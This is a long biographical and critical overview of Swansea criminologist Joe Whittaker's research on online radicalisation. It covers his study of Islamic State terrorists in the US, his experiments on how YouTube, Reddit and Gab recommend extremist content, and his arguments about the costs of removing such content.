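# The career and research of Joe Whittaker, criminologist at Swansea University

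## Education, posts and professional networks

Joe Whittaker is a criminologist at Swansea University in Wales who studies how terrorists and extremists use the internet. Most of his work examines how much the internet contributes to terrorism. He accepts that terrorists use the internet heavily, as nearly everyone does, but doubts that this explains why they became terrorists. Politicians and newspapers have tended to give the internet a larger role, saying that people now become terrorists through what they watch and whom they meet on social media. Whittaker has approached the question through a database of Islamic State terrorists in the United States, experiments on the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and an argument about the drawbacks of deleting extremist material. He has also surveyed incels, men who build an identity around a perceived inability to form sexual or romantic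 relationships, and interviewed researchers who study extremism. His number in ORCID, an international register of researchers, is 0000-0001-7342-6369, which distinguishes him from others with the same name.

### What the terms mean

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs or to take part in political violence. Scholars agree that it is a process but have long disagreed about where it ends. Some say a person has radicalised once they endorse violence, whether or not they ever act, while others say the process ends only when the person acts. Whittaker (2022) devotes most of a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Online Radicalisation*, to this disagreement.

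The psychologist Randy Borum argues for treating radical belief and terrorist action separately, because most people with radical views never turn to terrorism and many terrorists never radicalised in the ordinary sense. Peter Neumann, a scholar of terrorism, objects that the behaviour makes no sense without the beliefs. He thinks that explaining why the IRA took up arms while the Tibetans stayed peaceful requires looking at what each group believed about when violence is permissible. Whittaker agrees with Neumann on this point, but for his own research he adopted a behavioural definition of radicalisation as the process of coming to engage in terrorism or violent extremist acts. The act must still be ideological, so an ordinary murder does not count.

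This definition suits empirical work because researchers can count acts recorded in court files and news reports. But Kris Christmann, whose objection Whittaker discusses, points out that it draws attention to the small group who go on to violence and away from the people who come to share their views but do nothing. Whittaker's findings about how terrorists came to act therefore don't show how far the internet spreads extremist beliefs among everyone else.

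The term "online radicalisation" adds a second difficulty. It refers to radicalisation in which the internet supposedly plays the main part, but it is unclear how much online activity is enough. Paul Gill and colleagues searched news articles from March 2015 and found that journalists used the term for anything from reading about events overseas to setting out an attack plan in a blog post. Marc Sageman, an early and influential writer on the subject, claimed in 2008 that online radicalisation had replaced the face-to-face kind, which seems to imply that people who radicalise online have little or no contact with other extremists in person. Other scholars consider only whether a person came to see violence as legitimate through online material and conversations, whatever else was going on in their life. In a literature search for a 2019 study, Whittaker and the legal scholar Stuart Macdonald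 found that only 21% of the sources on online radicalisation defined it.

Whether recent terrorists "radicalised online" depends almost entirely on how the phrase is defined. Most of them did if any relevant online activity counts, but few did if the internet must have replaced personal contact. Whittaker wrote that "it has never been clear to me what – exactly – the phrase means", and much of his later scepticism stems from this uncertainty.

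### Why the subject became urgent

Islamic State grew out of the militant Sunni resistance to the American occupation of Iraq and expanded into Syria during the civil war there. According to figures Whittaker cites, it controlled more than 100,000 square kilometres and over 11 million people at its peak in late 2014. Between 44,000 and 52,000 foreigners travelled to join it.

The group's rise coincided with the growth of social media, which it used well. Perhaps as many as 90,000 Twitter accounts sympathised with it. Foreign fighters posted about their daily lives in the territory it held, and its filmed killings reached news programmes around the world in 2014. The large platforms did little to stop this at first. In *The Unintended Consequences of the Removal of Terrorist Content*, Whittaker and Craanen (2025) write that companies began banning jihadist accounts much more rigorously at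 the end of 2015.

When Whittaker began his doctorate, hardly anyone had checked systematically whether Islamic State's recruits had radicalised online. Governments had made online radicalisation a priority because individual cases suggested that people were being recruited through the internet. Jake Bilardi, for example, left Australia for Syria at seventeen after extensive online "research", without belonging to any extremist circle at home.

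### From Hull to Swansea and Leiden

Whittaker took a first-class degree in politics and philosophy at the University of Hull in 2014 and stayed for an MA in international politics, with a focus on the Middle East. He finished it with distinction in 2015, and Hull awarded him its Parekh Prize. In an interview published years later by Swansea University, he recalled that Islamic State led the television news every night during his MA. He then saw an advertisement for a PhD at Swansea on online radicalisation and "immediately jumped at the opportunity".

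Whittaker started his doctorate, a joint one with Leiden University in the Netherlands, in 2016. His supervisors were Edwin Bakker at Leiden and Stuart Macdonald, Alastair Reed and Lella Nouri at Swansea. He spent the summer of 2017 at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, and in 2018 won a travel bursary to work with Hedayah, a think tank on countering violent extremism. In his acknowledgements, he credits Paul Gill of University College London, who later sat on his doctoral committee, with the advice that laid the foundations of the project.

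As a doctoral student, Whittaker lectured on a NATO training course in Ohrid, Macedonia, where he presented case studies of three people who had joined Islamic State's cause. He said the prevailing view among researchers was that the internet only helps radicalisation along, but his cases suggested that sometimes "social media plays a more significant role than originally thought", as Vigilance Security Magazine reported. By January 2022 his emphasis had changed. "It definitely happens, but online radicalisation isn't as big as we think it is," he told Leiden's news service in *Terrorists who use the internet are less successful* (2022). The two statements are compatible, since a few people may follow a mostly online path while the majority do not. His later view is somewhat more persuasive than it would be if he had expected a small effect from the start.

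Whittaker submitted his thesis at the beginning of 2020. Swansea appointed him as a tutor then, and as a lecturer that summer. His doctorate is dated 19 January 2022, the day he defended the thesis in Leiden, but the thesis describes the research and politics of roughly the start of 2020.

### Present post and teaching

Whittaker has since become a senior lecturer. His undated Swansea University staff page, *Dr Joe Whittaker*, lists him as Senior Lecturer in Cyber Threats and Programme Director of Cyber Threats. Several other profiles call him a lecturer, probably because they predate the promotion.

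In *Dr Joe Whittaker*, an undated interview for the magazine Policing Insight, Staniforth introduces Whittaker as Programme Director of the MA in Cyber Crime and Terrorism. Swansea University lists that degree's dissertation and weekly guest lectures among the modules under his name. This is consistent with his running the MA but does not show whether he still does.

The rest of the list is close to his research. In "Online Propaganda and Radicalisation", students work with recent extremist material from several ideologies, then study how people radicalise and whether the internet enables, amplifies or sometimes constrains extremism. "Countering Violent Extremism Online" covers theories of persuasion and the available responses, including counter-narratives, which are messages meant to undercut extremist propaganda. Students learn to design and run their own counter-narrative campaign.

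He also teaches "Crime and the Limits of Free Speech", which starts with the philosophy of free speech and compares Britain with the United States and mainland Europe. One topic is how a country should respond when someone abroad commits a speech crime on a platform governed by a third country's laws. Outside his specialism, he teaches an introductory module, "Criminology, Crime and Society", which covers what counts as crime.

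### Research centres and networks

Whittaker is based at Swansea's Cyber Threats Research Centre (CYTREC), where he was a doctoral candidate. Its staff come from law, criminology, political science, linguistics and psychology, and study terrorism, extremism, cybercrime and the sexual exploitation of children online. According to Swansea University's *Cyber Threats Research Centre*, the centre involves outside organisations at every stage of a project. Its partners include the defence think tank RUSI, the children's charity NSPCC and Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist material. Whittaker has credited the mix of disciplines with changing how he thinks about academic problems.

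Whittaker is a member of VOX-Pol, a wider network of universities that study violent online political extremism. It began in 2014 as a five-year project with more than €5 million in funding, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of EU-funded research. VOX-Pol's *An Introduction* gives its current size as 30 institutions in 12 countries. The network publishes a weekly blog and regular research reports, maintains an online library and runs a summer school for doctoral students and early-career researchers. Maura Conway of Dublin City University founded the network, and in 2022 she announced that Macdonald would take over as coordinator, which moved its leadership to Swansea.

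Macdonald also directs the newer VOX-Pol Institute. In 2026 it produced a report on artificial intelligence and violent extremism with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. Whittaker listed both the institute and his Swansea department as affiliations in his December 2025 article with Anne Craanen on content removal.

His main affiliation outside Wales is with the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank that studies terrorism and advises governments on how to respond to it. He has been a research fellow there since his doctoral years. His undated ICCT profile, *Joe Whittaker*, also lists political polarisation on social media and heuristic decision making among his interests. When he defended his doctoral thesis, he also belonged to a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism,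 which large technology companies set up. The group dealt with content-sharing algorithms and "positive interventions", which are attempts to steer users away from extremism instead of deleting what they see.

### Collaborators

Stuart Macdonald has mattered most to Whittaker's career. He supervised Whittaker's doctorate and wrote with him on the muddled definitions of online radicalisation. According to VOX-Pol, Macdonald is a professor of law who co-directs CYTREC, leads the two VOX-Pol bodies and is the lead organiser of the biennial Terrorism and Social Media conference. Alastair Reed, an associate professor at CYTREC who also supervised the doctorate, worked with Whittaker on the recommendation experiments, as did Fabio Votta and Seán Looney, a fellow member of VOX-Pol. Chamin Herath worked with Whittaker on a further analysis of the Islamic State database. Craanen, his co-author on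 content removal, is a doctoral candidate at Swansea.

Whittaker researches incels with two psychologists, Andrew Thomas and William Costello. Conway, a professor of international security who has held a joint post at Swansea alongside her Dublin chair, works with him on the harm that studying extremism can do to researchers. He and Conway both contributed to *Online Extremism and Terrorism Researchers' Security, Safety, and Resilience* (Pearson, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) and to a chapter in a new Routledge handbook, from which VOX-Pol's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) is an excerpt.

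This network is small, and its members' roles overlap. Macdonald, for example, is also one of the handbook's editors. Such overlap is normal in a young specialism and is not evidence against the findings, but it means agreement from researchers outside the group should count for more than agreement within it.

### Two aims

In the interview with Swansea University, Whittaker named two goals for his research. The first is to produce knowledge for its own sake, free from outside interests, and pass it on to students. The second is to be useful to people who can change things: governments, police, technology companies and practitioners. He conceded that there is "sometimes a balancing game" between them.

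In such an arrangement, researchers risk telling their audience what it already believes. Whittaker's message to policymakers has mostly been unwelcome, or at least inconvenient. In the conclusion of his thesis, he criticised the British government's 2019 white paper on online harms because he saw little reason to think its plans for terrorist content would reduce terrorism. In the interview, he said that counter-terrorism policy had become very focused on the internet, possibly at the expense of work with people on the ground.

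## The doctoral study of Islamic State terrorists in the United States

Most research on terrorism and the internet had examined the propaganda that groups put online, so researchers had to guess at its effect on readers. Whittaker wanted to know what people had done, online and offline, before they acted for Islamic State. He thought the group was a good test case because its propaganda was so extensive. If online material drives people into terrorism, the effect should be visible among Islamic State's recruits.

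### Building the database

Whittaker drew his names from three sources. The Program on Extremism at George Washington University keeps court records on people facing charges related to Islamic State, and had 166 cases by the end of 2018. Its researchers had also listed 72 Americans who reached jihadist groups in Syria and Iraq, many of whom were never charged. To find attackers, he went through 365 American incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks worldwide. After he removed duplicates and people who did not meet his criteria, 201 remained. He compiled a file on each from court documents, press releases, academic work and news reports.

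Whittaker did not require formal membership, because Islamic State encouraged sympathisers to act in its name wherever they were. To be included, a person had to have expressed support for the group or consumed its material, and then committed what American law would treat as terrorism, mainly for ideological reasons. They also needed a real connection to the United States, such as living there or facing charges there. Whittaker excluded a married couple who had lied about the whereabouts of their sons, who had joined the group, because he found no evidence that the parents supported it.

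The study uses the word "terrorist" broadly. About half of the 201 people in its database travelled to Islamic State territory or tried to, and only 55 carried out or planned an attack. Others sent money or helped someone else.

The articles based on the database cover 231 people because Whittaker kept adding to it. The thesis includes cases up to 31 December 2018, and the articles extend this to the spring of 2020. By then the Program on Extremism's collection had grown to 205, and he had added a list of Americans who joined jihadists outside Syria and Iraq. Four coders, including Chamin Herath, went through all the files again from scratch in June 2020.

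Whittaker took most of his categories from Paul Gill and colleagues' work on British terrorists so that he could compare the results. One group of behaviours involved contact with like-minded people online: reinforcing beliefs, spreading propaganda, supporting or recruiting others, and seeking approval from a religious authority. The other involved learning and planning, which included reading ideological material, choosing a target and preparing for a journey or attack. He also recorded offline equivalents, the social media platforms people used, and whether the plot succeeded. He counted an attack as successful if it went ahead, even if nobody died, and a journey as successful if the traveller reached Islamic State territory. He counted financiers and helpers as successful if the plot they supported succeeded.

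For most behaviours, coders could choose only "present" or "not enough information to code as present". The analysis then treated unreported behaviours as if they had not happened. Whittaker defends this by pointing out that court papers and newspapers rarely mention what a terrorist did not do. But it makes terrorists with little recorded about them look inactive, which affects almost every result below.

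### The four findings

Whittaker published the main results in the journal Criminology and Public Policy as *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (2021). He found that 92% of the 231 had used the internet to communicate with like-minded people or to learn about or plan their actions. This did not surprise him, because about nine in ten American adults use the internet. About 80% used social media, and the most used platforms were Facebook (108 users), Twitter (54) and YouTube (50). Only about a fifth of the sample used end-to-end encryption, which prevents a platform from reading its users' messages.

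Whittaker also found that online contact had not replaced meeting in person. People with an online network had about seven times the odds of also having an offline one, and those who learned or planned online had about four times the odds of also doing so offline. Omar Mateen, for example, who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, drove around the city inspecting targets more than a week before the attack and searched Google for "downtown Orlando nightclubs" minutes before it.

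Those ratios probably overstate the connection between online and offline activity. Longer court files tend to record more behaviour of every kind, so the two would appear together even if they were unrelated. The FBI also supplied some of the offline contact. In one of the article's examples, Emanuel Lutchman plotted a New Year's Eve attack on a bar in Rochester, New York, under the online direction of a man in Syria. His offline planning consisted of meetings with three undercover agents. Whittaker counted agents as genuine contacts because he was interested in whom plotters believed they were meeting. That is reasonable for studying plotters' intentions, but meetings with agents are weaker evidence that extremists still need to meet each other in person.

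Thirdly, internet use varied little with the type of plot. Gill and colleagues had found that British bombers were more likely to learn online than other attackers, and that people acting alone were more likely to do so than members of a cell. Whittaker found no such pattern for bombers or for attacks on well-defended targets, and the lone actors in his sample were less likely to learn online. Several of them seem to have attacked on impulse, with almost no preparation. He suggested that nearly everyone now uses the internet, whatever they are planning. But only 68 people in the sample had planned attacks, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

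The fourth finding, which drew the most attention, was that people who used the internet were less likely to succeed. The odds of success for those with an online network were 0.35 times the odds for those without one. For those who learned or planned online, the odds were 0.19 times those of people who did not. Both groups were also more likely to be already known to the security services.

### How large the gap is

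These figures are ratios of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which make the gap seem wider than it is. The thesis allows a more direct comparison between the 163 of its 201 people who used social media in connection with their plot or network and the 38 who did not. Its tables imply the following results.

| | People | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used social media | 163 | 58 | 36% |
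| Did not | 38 | 23 | 61% |

The odds ratio is 0.36, but people who did not use social media succeeded only about 1.7 times as often as those who did.

Whittaker wrote in the thesis that people who learned or planned online were "one-seventh as likely" to succeed. This figure seems to rest on a misprint. His table gives an odds ratio of .134, but the counts produce .314. Of the 178 people who learned or planned online, 66 (37%) succeeded, compared with 15 of the other 23 (65%), which is still a substantial difference.

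### Why plots by internet users failed

Whittaker's main explanation is carelessness. Heather Coffman, who went to prison for helping someone travel to Syria, had a Facebook profile picture showing armed men, Islamic State's black flag and a slogan praising the mujahideen. The FBI heard about her and sent an undercover agent, whom she also tried to help travel. Whittaker says her case was fairly typical. He adds that investigators with a warrant can search a suspect's accounts and messages, so online activity may help them build a case against someone they already suspect. Both explanations bear on whether platforms should delete such material.

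The statistics don't clearly support either explanation. When Whittaker tested several behaviours together in the thesis, contact with an online network predicted failure, while online learning or planning was not a significant predictor. In the 2021 article, which had more cases, new coding and an extra control for acting alone, he singled out learning or planning as the predictor. Careless posting fits the first result much better than the second, since reading bomb-making instructions or booking a flight does not make anyone's views public. Encryption made no significant difference to success in either version, although few people used it.

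Cause and effect may also be reversed. An undercover agent was involved in 43% of the thesis's cases. The FBI might have provided an online "network" to someone already under suspicion, whose plot then had little chance of succeeding. Whittaker acknowledges that he cannot determine the direction of causation from his data.

The police caught most of the people in the sample (78% in the thesis and 83% in the article), so the database may miss many successful terrorists. That would make the success rates too low for both internet users and non-users, but the odds ratio would stay the same as long as the missing people used the internet about as much as the successful ones Whittaker found. The ratio would be misleading only if the missing people were unusually active online, and such people seem less likely than most to escape notice.

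Missing information is a more serious problem. Whittaker notes that far less is known about successful travellers, most of whom never faced charges and so have no court records. One man in the thesis reached Syria without any recorded contact with other extremists, online or offline, which Whittaker finds hard to believe. Someone like this is recorded as a successful terrorist who avoided the internet. It would not take many such errors to change the result. If ten of the 23 successful people who apparently stayed off social media had in fact used it, the success rates would be 39% for users and 46% for non-users. Whittaker removed the people he could find nothing about, which reduces the bias, but those with only a little information remain in the data.

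Other researchers have reached similar results with different samples. START (2018), an American consortium that studies terrorism, found that the US extremists most active on social media had lower success rates in both travel and attacks. Its data probably include many of the same people as Whittaker's, so this is only partly independent support. *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid and Ariza, 2022) is a better check. It covers 439 jihadists in eight Western countries between 2014 and 2021, including the perpetrators of every known completed attack, and found that those who had radicalised offline were three times as likely to succeed as those who had radicalised online. Journalists and investigators closely examine people who complete attacks, so missing records are a less plausible explanation for this result.

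Whittaker is probably right that terrorists who rely on the internet fail more often, but it is unclear how much more often and what share of the failures careless posting explains.

### Three dynamics of radicalisation

For the second half of the thesis, Whittaker read the files repeatedly for recurring themes, a method known as grounded theory, because counting behaviours cannot show what they meant to the people involved. He identified three dynamics.

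The first is performance. Besides consuming propaganda, people discussed it, shared it and made their own, and in doing so they presented themselves to their peers as committed believers. Whittaker calls this "staged authenticity". It would also help to explain the carelessness, because someone who wants other supporters to admire their commitment has a reason to display it even where the FBI can see it.

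The second concerns women, of whom the thesis includes only 20. Many used the internet to get around the restrictions that jihadist circles place on women offline, and built a radical identity that would have been difficult to sustain in person. Whittaker describes some as influencers and others as communicating mainly with individual peers, while a further group, the "offliners", does not fit the pattern. In his statistical tests, women were no more likely than men to use the internet. The two results are compatible, since women could use it just as often for different reasons. However, a theory based on so few cases needs testing elsewhere.

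He calls the third a "buyers' market". The internet offers a would-be terrorist almost limitless information with few restrictions, so they can look for whatever meets their needs, whether that is a religious justification or advice on crossing a border. This idea emphasises what people seek, whereas much writing on online radicalisation treats them as passive targets of recruiters. It also gives the internet a larger role than the statistical half of the thesis might suggest, because having plenty to choose from could matter a great deal to someone who would have found nothing locally.

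### Four types of pathway

Herath and Whittaker returned to the 231 cases in *Online Radicalisation: Moving Beyond a Simple Dichotomy*. They used cluster analysis, a statistical technique that sorts cases into groups with similar characteristics, on 34 online and offline behaviours. From the results they described four pathways:

- Integrated: extensive contact with other extremists both online and offline, usually as part of a group plot.
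- Encouraged: more activity online, at the expense of offline contact.
- Isolated: little interaction with anyone in either setting.
- Enclosed: more contact offline, with the internet still useful for planning.

The "encouraged" pathway comes closest to what people usually mean by online radicalisation, so Herath and Whittaker do not deny that online radicalisation exists. They argue that it lies on a spectrum and that very few people are at either end. When they first grouped the 231 people by social contact, 166 fell into a cluster in which everyone had an online network, and 83% of that cluster also had contact with extremists offline.

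The study presents the four types as simplified models, and few real cases will match one exactly. The boundaries between types are also not sharp. The initial groupings scored 0.3, which counts as "fair", on a scale where 1 would mean perfectly distinct clusters. The isolated type is the least secure because the same coding rule applies to it. Some of its members may have been loners, while others may just have left few records.

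### Whether "online" and "offline" still make sense

Drawing on this work, Whittaker argues more broadly that online and offline life can no longer be separated. He makes this argument in "Rethinking Online Radicalization" (2022) and in a paper for Europol that uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word "onlife". Going online was a deliberate act in the 1990s, but most people now carry a phone that is always connected. Some cases in the database combined online and offline activity. Groups held "viewing parties", where they watched Islamic State videos together and talked about them. One man bought gift cards in shops, then sent them through an encrypted app to people he believed were fighters in Syria.

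This is a persuasive criticism of policies that concentrate on the internet alone, but a weaker reason to abandon the distinction, which Whittaker's own findings depend on. He had to separate online from offline activity to show that online contact had not replaced meetings in person and that internet users' plots failed more often. Even for people who are always connected, it remains useful to ask whether they met fellow extremists in person and whether they would have become involved without the internet.

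### Studies that give the internet a larger role

Jonathan Kenyon, Jens Binder and Christopher Baker-Beall asked roughly that question about convicted extremists in England and Wales. They used risk assessments from the prison and probation service, which are far more detailed than news reports, to classify each person as having radicalised mainly online, mainly face to face, or through both. Their first study, published by the UK government, covered people sentenced up to 2017 and found that the internet had become more prominent over time. A second study extended the coverage to the end of 2021. According to Bournemouth University (2022), it found that terrorists had become more likely to radicalise online, but that plots involving the internet were more likely to fail.

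They therefore agree with Whittaker about failed plots. Their first study also found that people who had radicalised mainly online were the least engaged with an extremist cause and had the lowest intent and capability to commit violence. Some may have failed because they were less committed or less competent from the start, and might have done so even if they had never posted anything.

The disagreement is over how common mainly online radicalisation has become. Whittaker recorded whether a behaviour occurred, so one meeting with another extremist is enough to count a person as active both online and offline. Kenyon and his colleagues judged which influence was stronger, so they could still classify someone who attended a single meeting after a year in chat groups as mainly online. The two classifications could both be right about the same person, but Kenyon and his colleagues' results count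 against any suggestion that the balance between online and offline influence has stayed the same, and their method is better suited to detecting a shift.

Differences in the law may explain part of the trend. Viewing terrorist propaganda can be punished with up to fifteen years in prison in Britain, while American free-speech law protects much of this material. A British sample will therefore include people whose offence was online activity, few of whom would have qualified for Whittaker's database. American research also suggests that the role of social media grew. START's researchers judged it to be a primary cause of radicalisation in 1% of cases between 2005 and 2010, and in 17% between 2011 and 2016.

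Whittaker's data also end in 2020, when Facebook was still the platform his subjects used most. Nicolas Stockhammer's 2025 article "From TikTok to Terrorism?" examines lone attackers in Europe since October 2023, several of them very young, and treats online radicalisation as central. Because it covers only selected attackers, it cannot establish how common online radicalisation is among terrorists in general. Whittaker's database consists of Americans, most of them adults who acted around 2015, so it cannot show that teenagers on TikTok are radicalising in the same way as their predecessors.

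## Research on recommendation algorithms and the removal of extremist content

Whittaker's database recorded what terrorists did online but not what platforms showed them. By 2019 many politicians and journalists suspected that what platforms showed users mattered a great deal. After the Christchurch shootings that March, dozens of governments promised to review algorithms that might push users towards violent extremist material, and newspapers ran stories about people supposedly radicalised by YouTube. They were worried about recommender systems, the software that suggests posts, videos or accounts to users, often based on their past behaviour.

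### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the narrowed range of content that a platform's algorithm selects for a user without the user's choice. An echo chamber is also a like-minded environment, but one that users choose or are driven into. Writers on extremism often confuse the two, although they need different remedies. Changing an algorithm might widen the range of content that someone in a filter bubble sees, but it would do little for people who seek out views like their own.

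Recommender systems only partly determine what people watch on YouTube, because the platform picks the videos it suggests but users decide whether to click. Whittaker and his co-authors therefore asked only whether these systems amplify extreme content, meaning that they promote it at the expense of more moderate content.

### The experiment on YouTube, Reddit and Gab

Most earlier studies had used YouTube's interface for software developers to find which videos the site treated as related. That method shows what YouTube might recommend to someone with no viewing history, but not how a history changes the recommendations. In *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021), Whittaker, Looney and colleagues used automated accounts that built up viewing histories.

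On YouTube, the researchers set up three identical accounts, each subscribed to ten far-right channels and ten apolitical ones on subjects such as sport and weather. For the first week, the accounts only opened the homepage twice a day, and the researchers recorded the 18 videos it showed. In the second week, one account watched ten videos per visit, seven from far-right channels and three from apolitical ones. Another watched the reverse mix, and the third continued only to open the homepage. On Reddit, the researchers followed the same plan with discussion forums instead of channels and recorded the top 25 posts each time.

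The researchers had to use a simpler study design for Gab, a small social network with many far-right users. They compared its "Popular" and "Controversial" timelines, which they took to be algorithmic, with "Latest", which shows recent posts. Technical faults on the site limited them to five sessions.

Two of the researchers then sorted everything on a scale that the terrorism scholar Donald Holbrook devised. Extreme content justifies or glorifies violence, or portrays people as less than human. Fringe content is radical, and may be abusive about a group, but does not justify violence. Everything else is Moderate.

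| Platform | Items | Moderate | Fringe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,443 | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| Reddit | 2,100 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Gab | 1,271 | 64% | 29% | 7% |

Once the far-right viewing began, YouTube was twice as likely as before to show that account Extreme videos, and 1.39 times as likely to show it Fringe ones. It also placed Extreme videos higher than Moderate ones, at a median position of 5 among the 18, compared with 10. *Personalisation Algorithms & Extremist Content Online* (Reed, Whittaker and colleagues, 2019), an earlier presentation of the results, reports that in the second week Extreme videos appeared in all but one of the far-right account's sessions, but in only three sessions of the account that watched mostly apolitical videos.

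Reddit showed no significant increase in Extreme or Fringe posts. Gab's "Popular" timeline ranked Fringe posts above Moderate ones, but none of its timelines significantly promoted Extreme posts. Gab still had the largest share of Extreme content of the three platforms, which suggests that its users were responsible for the site's tone.

The YouTube result is plausible, since a system that learns what people watch should offer them more of it, but the evidence is weak. With one account per condition, the researchers could not separate the effect of the viewing from quirks of the account, even with repeated visits. There were only 85 Extreme videos, counting repeats. Coders judged videos on the first five minutes, though many ran for hours. The Reddit result is even weaker, because 30 Extreme posts across three accounts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

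The accounts in the experiment already followed ten far-right channels, and the article does not separate those channels' new videos from videos by channels the account had never seen. The experiment shows that a viewer of far-right videos got more of them, but not that YouTube led anyone from moderate material to extreme material.

YouTube has also changed since the experiment began. The data come from 21 January to 4 February 2019. On 25 January, YouTube announced that it would recommend less misinformation and fewer conspiracy videos, and it made further changes that summer.

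### Why exposure is not radicalisation

Even a much larger experiment with automated accounts would measure only exposure, because such accounts cannot form beliefs. People ignore many recommendations, and those who click on an extremist video may already agree with it. In *Recommendation Systems and Extremism*, Whittaker (2022) concluded that there was "insufficient evidence" for claims that algorithms radicalise people. He observed that the case was weaker in studies that took more of the other factors into account.

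He based this on a longer review for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Saltman's *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (2022) presents the review alongside other papers from the forum's working groups. The forum was founded by industry and funds those who lead such projects, so it had an interest in the findings. Whittaker still reported that ten of the 15 studies he found suggested that recommender systems can promote extremist content. Two found minimal effects, and one found that YouTube steered people away from such content. His own experiment had mixed results, and the remaining study found an effect only in combination with users' social networks.

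The result of ten out of 15 is less decisive than it sounds, because Whittaker's review describes five of the ten as mixed. One of those five, by Annie Chen and colleagues, tracked what Americans watched on YouTube. More than 98% of recommendations led to neither "extremist" channels nor the milder "alternative" ones. After someone watched a video from an extremist channel, though, 29% of the recommendations were for more videos from such channels. Nearly all the people who watched these channels had already reported high levels of racial resentment in a survey.

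The study of social networks involved 96 young men in East Jerusalem who were new to Twitter. Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues had some of them reject all of the platform's automated suggestions. This had no direct effect on whether they thought suicide bombing could be justified, but it seemed to matter in combination with the kind of network a person had. That would be consistent with friends and contacts influencing how people interpret the content they see.

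Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, found a similar pattern in 23 studies of YouTube alone, covering misinformation and content unsafe for children as well as extremism. Fourteen studies implicated the recommender system, two did not, and seven had mixed results. Only four took personalisation into account, so most of the evidence has the weakness that Whittaker's experiment was designed to avoid.

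### Later audits of YouTube

Later research mostly suggests that the algorithm plays a modest role. In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) audited the site with real users. They found mild echo chambers, caused mainly by what users chose to watch. The algorithm kept recommending videos similar to the current one, but these did not become increasingly extreme. This is compatible with the 2021 experiment, in which YouTube also recommended more far-right content after far-right viewing. According to The Markup, the project began in 2020, so it provides little evidence about YouTube's present algorithm despite its publication date.

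In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) measured attitudes as well as exposure, as Whittaker had urged researchers to do. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support groups that broke the law or used violence for a cause they shared. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories. The 52 regular viewers who had become markedly more extreme watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than the 286 whose views had stayed about the same. But the first group's exposure to both kinds of language fell during the year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the videos were driving the change. The study also did not separate the effect of recommendations from that of people's own searches and subscriptions.

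Some extremists say that recommendation algorithms played a part in their radicalisation. Byline Times' *How YouTube’s Algorithm Pushed People Into Neo-Nazism* (2026) reports on a study of podcasts, interviews and articles by 40 members of Patriotic Alternative, a British far-right group. The study concluded that YouTube's autoplay function had carried members from right-wing and libertarian videos to neo-Nazi ones. Whittaker's review includes similar testimony from interviews with 44 Islamists in Germany and Austria. This evidence deserves some weight because an audit that averages over ordinary users could easily miss a path that only a few people take. But it relies on people's own recollections, and there is no comparison with viewers who saw the same videos and never joined an extremist group.

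Reviews have not settled the matter. Inderscience's *What did video kill?* (2025) summarises a review of 56 studies of YouTube, which found only that algorithms designed to hold users' attention can, in some cases, be associated with users regularly seeing like-minded content. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of that platform were hard to reproduce and stayed valid only briefly. It is fairly well established that YouTube has offered more extremist videos to people who watch them, but there is much less evidence that it has drawn in large numbers of people with no prior interest.

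### Borderline content and the case for co-regulation

The 2021 experiment did not use legal categories, and much of the material it classed as Fringe was probably lawful. Platforms call such material "borderline content", meaning that it is legal and not clearly terrorist or violent, but they do not want to promote it. They usually downrank it, which means leaving it online but showing it lower in recommendations or not recommending it. In 2017 YouTube began placing some inflammatory religious and supremacist videos behind a warning, with no recommendations, advertising income or comments. According to YouTube's figures, this reduced views of these videos by an average of 80%.

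Reed and colleagues recommended measures like these in 2019 as a constructive balance between free speech and safety. Whittaker and colleagues were more cautious in their 2021 article, because someone has to decide what counts as borderline. Tech Against Terrorism had objected that when governments press companies to hide lawful speech, they create rules that no legislature has passed, based on words nobody can define precisely, such as "harmful". The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator wanted to make platforms liable for what they recommend, and pointed out that they already detect copyrighted material automatically. Whittaker and colleagues replied that extremism has a far larger grey area than copyright, so companies facing liability would probably suppress too much.

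They don't want to leave the matter to the companies either, because polarising content may keep people watching and firms tend to act hastily after bad publicity. But governments are slow. Britain first proposed its online harms law in 2017 and had still not put it before Parliament when the article came out. Transparency rules help only a little, since a user who learns why a video appeared may watch it anyway, especially if it is agreeable.

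Whittaker and his co-authors propose co-regulation, in which governments, companies and civil society jointly develop binding rules within a legal framework. They suggest that a communications regulator such as Britain's Ofcom could audit the algorithms, perhaps by running a much larger version of their experiment.

This would be more accountable than leaving each company to write its own rules. But it only partly answers the free-speech objection, because an agreement among officials, firms and charities is not a law. The article acknowledges that the question of who decides remains open. Whittaker's later work draws on more specific safeguards from Stuart Macdonald and Katy Vaughan, who call for clearer definitions of borderline content, proportionate downranking, and openness about when platforms use it.

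### The costs of removing content

In *How Content Removal Might Help Terrorists* (2019), Whittaker built on his doctoral research to argue that stopping terrorist content and stopping terrorism are different goals that may conflict. Plotters who used social media failed more often. Over half the people in his database had shared their views on platforms where they had little control over their audience, and other users often reported them. He described most plotters as "not the sharpest tools in the shed" and worried that driving them off the main platforms would make them more cautious.

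He acknowledged that removal had also deprived Islamic State of most of its online reach, and that its recruiters had often made first contact on Twitter. In another article from that period, *Regulating terrorist content online*, Watkin and Whittaker argued that rules designed for the largest companies would not suit smaller ones. Terrorists had used more than 330 platforms, many of them run by only a few people, and a small firm facing a short deadline might delete lawful posts to be safe.

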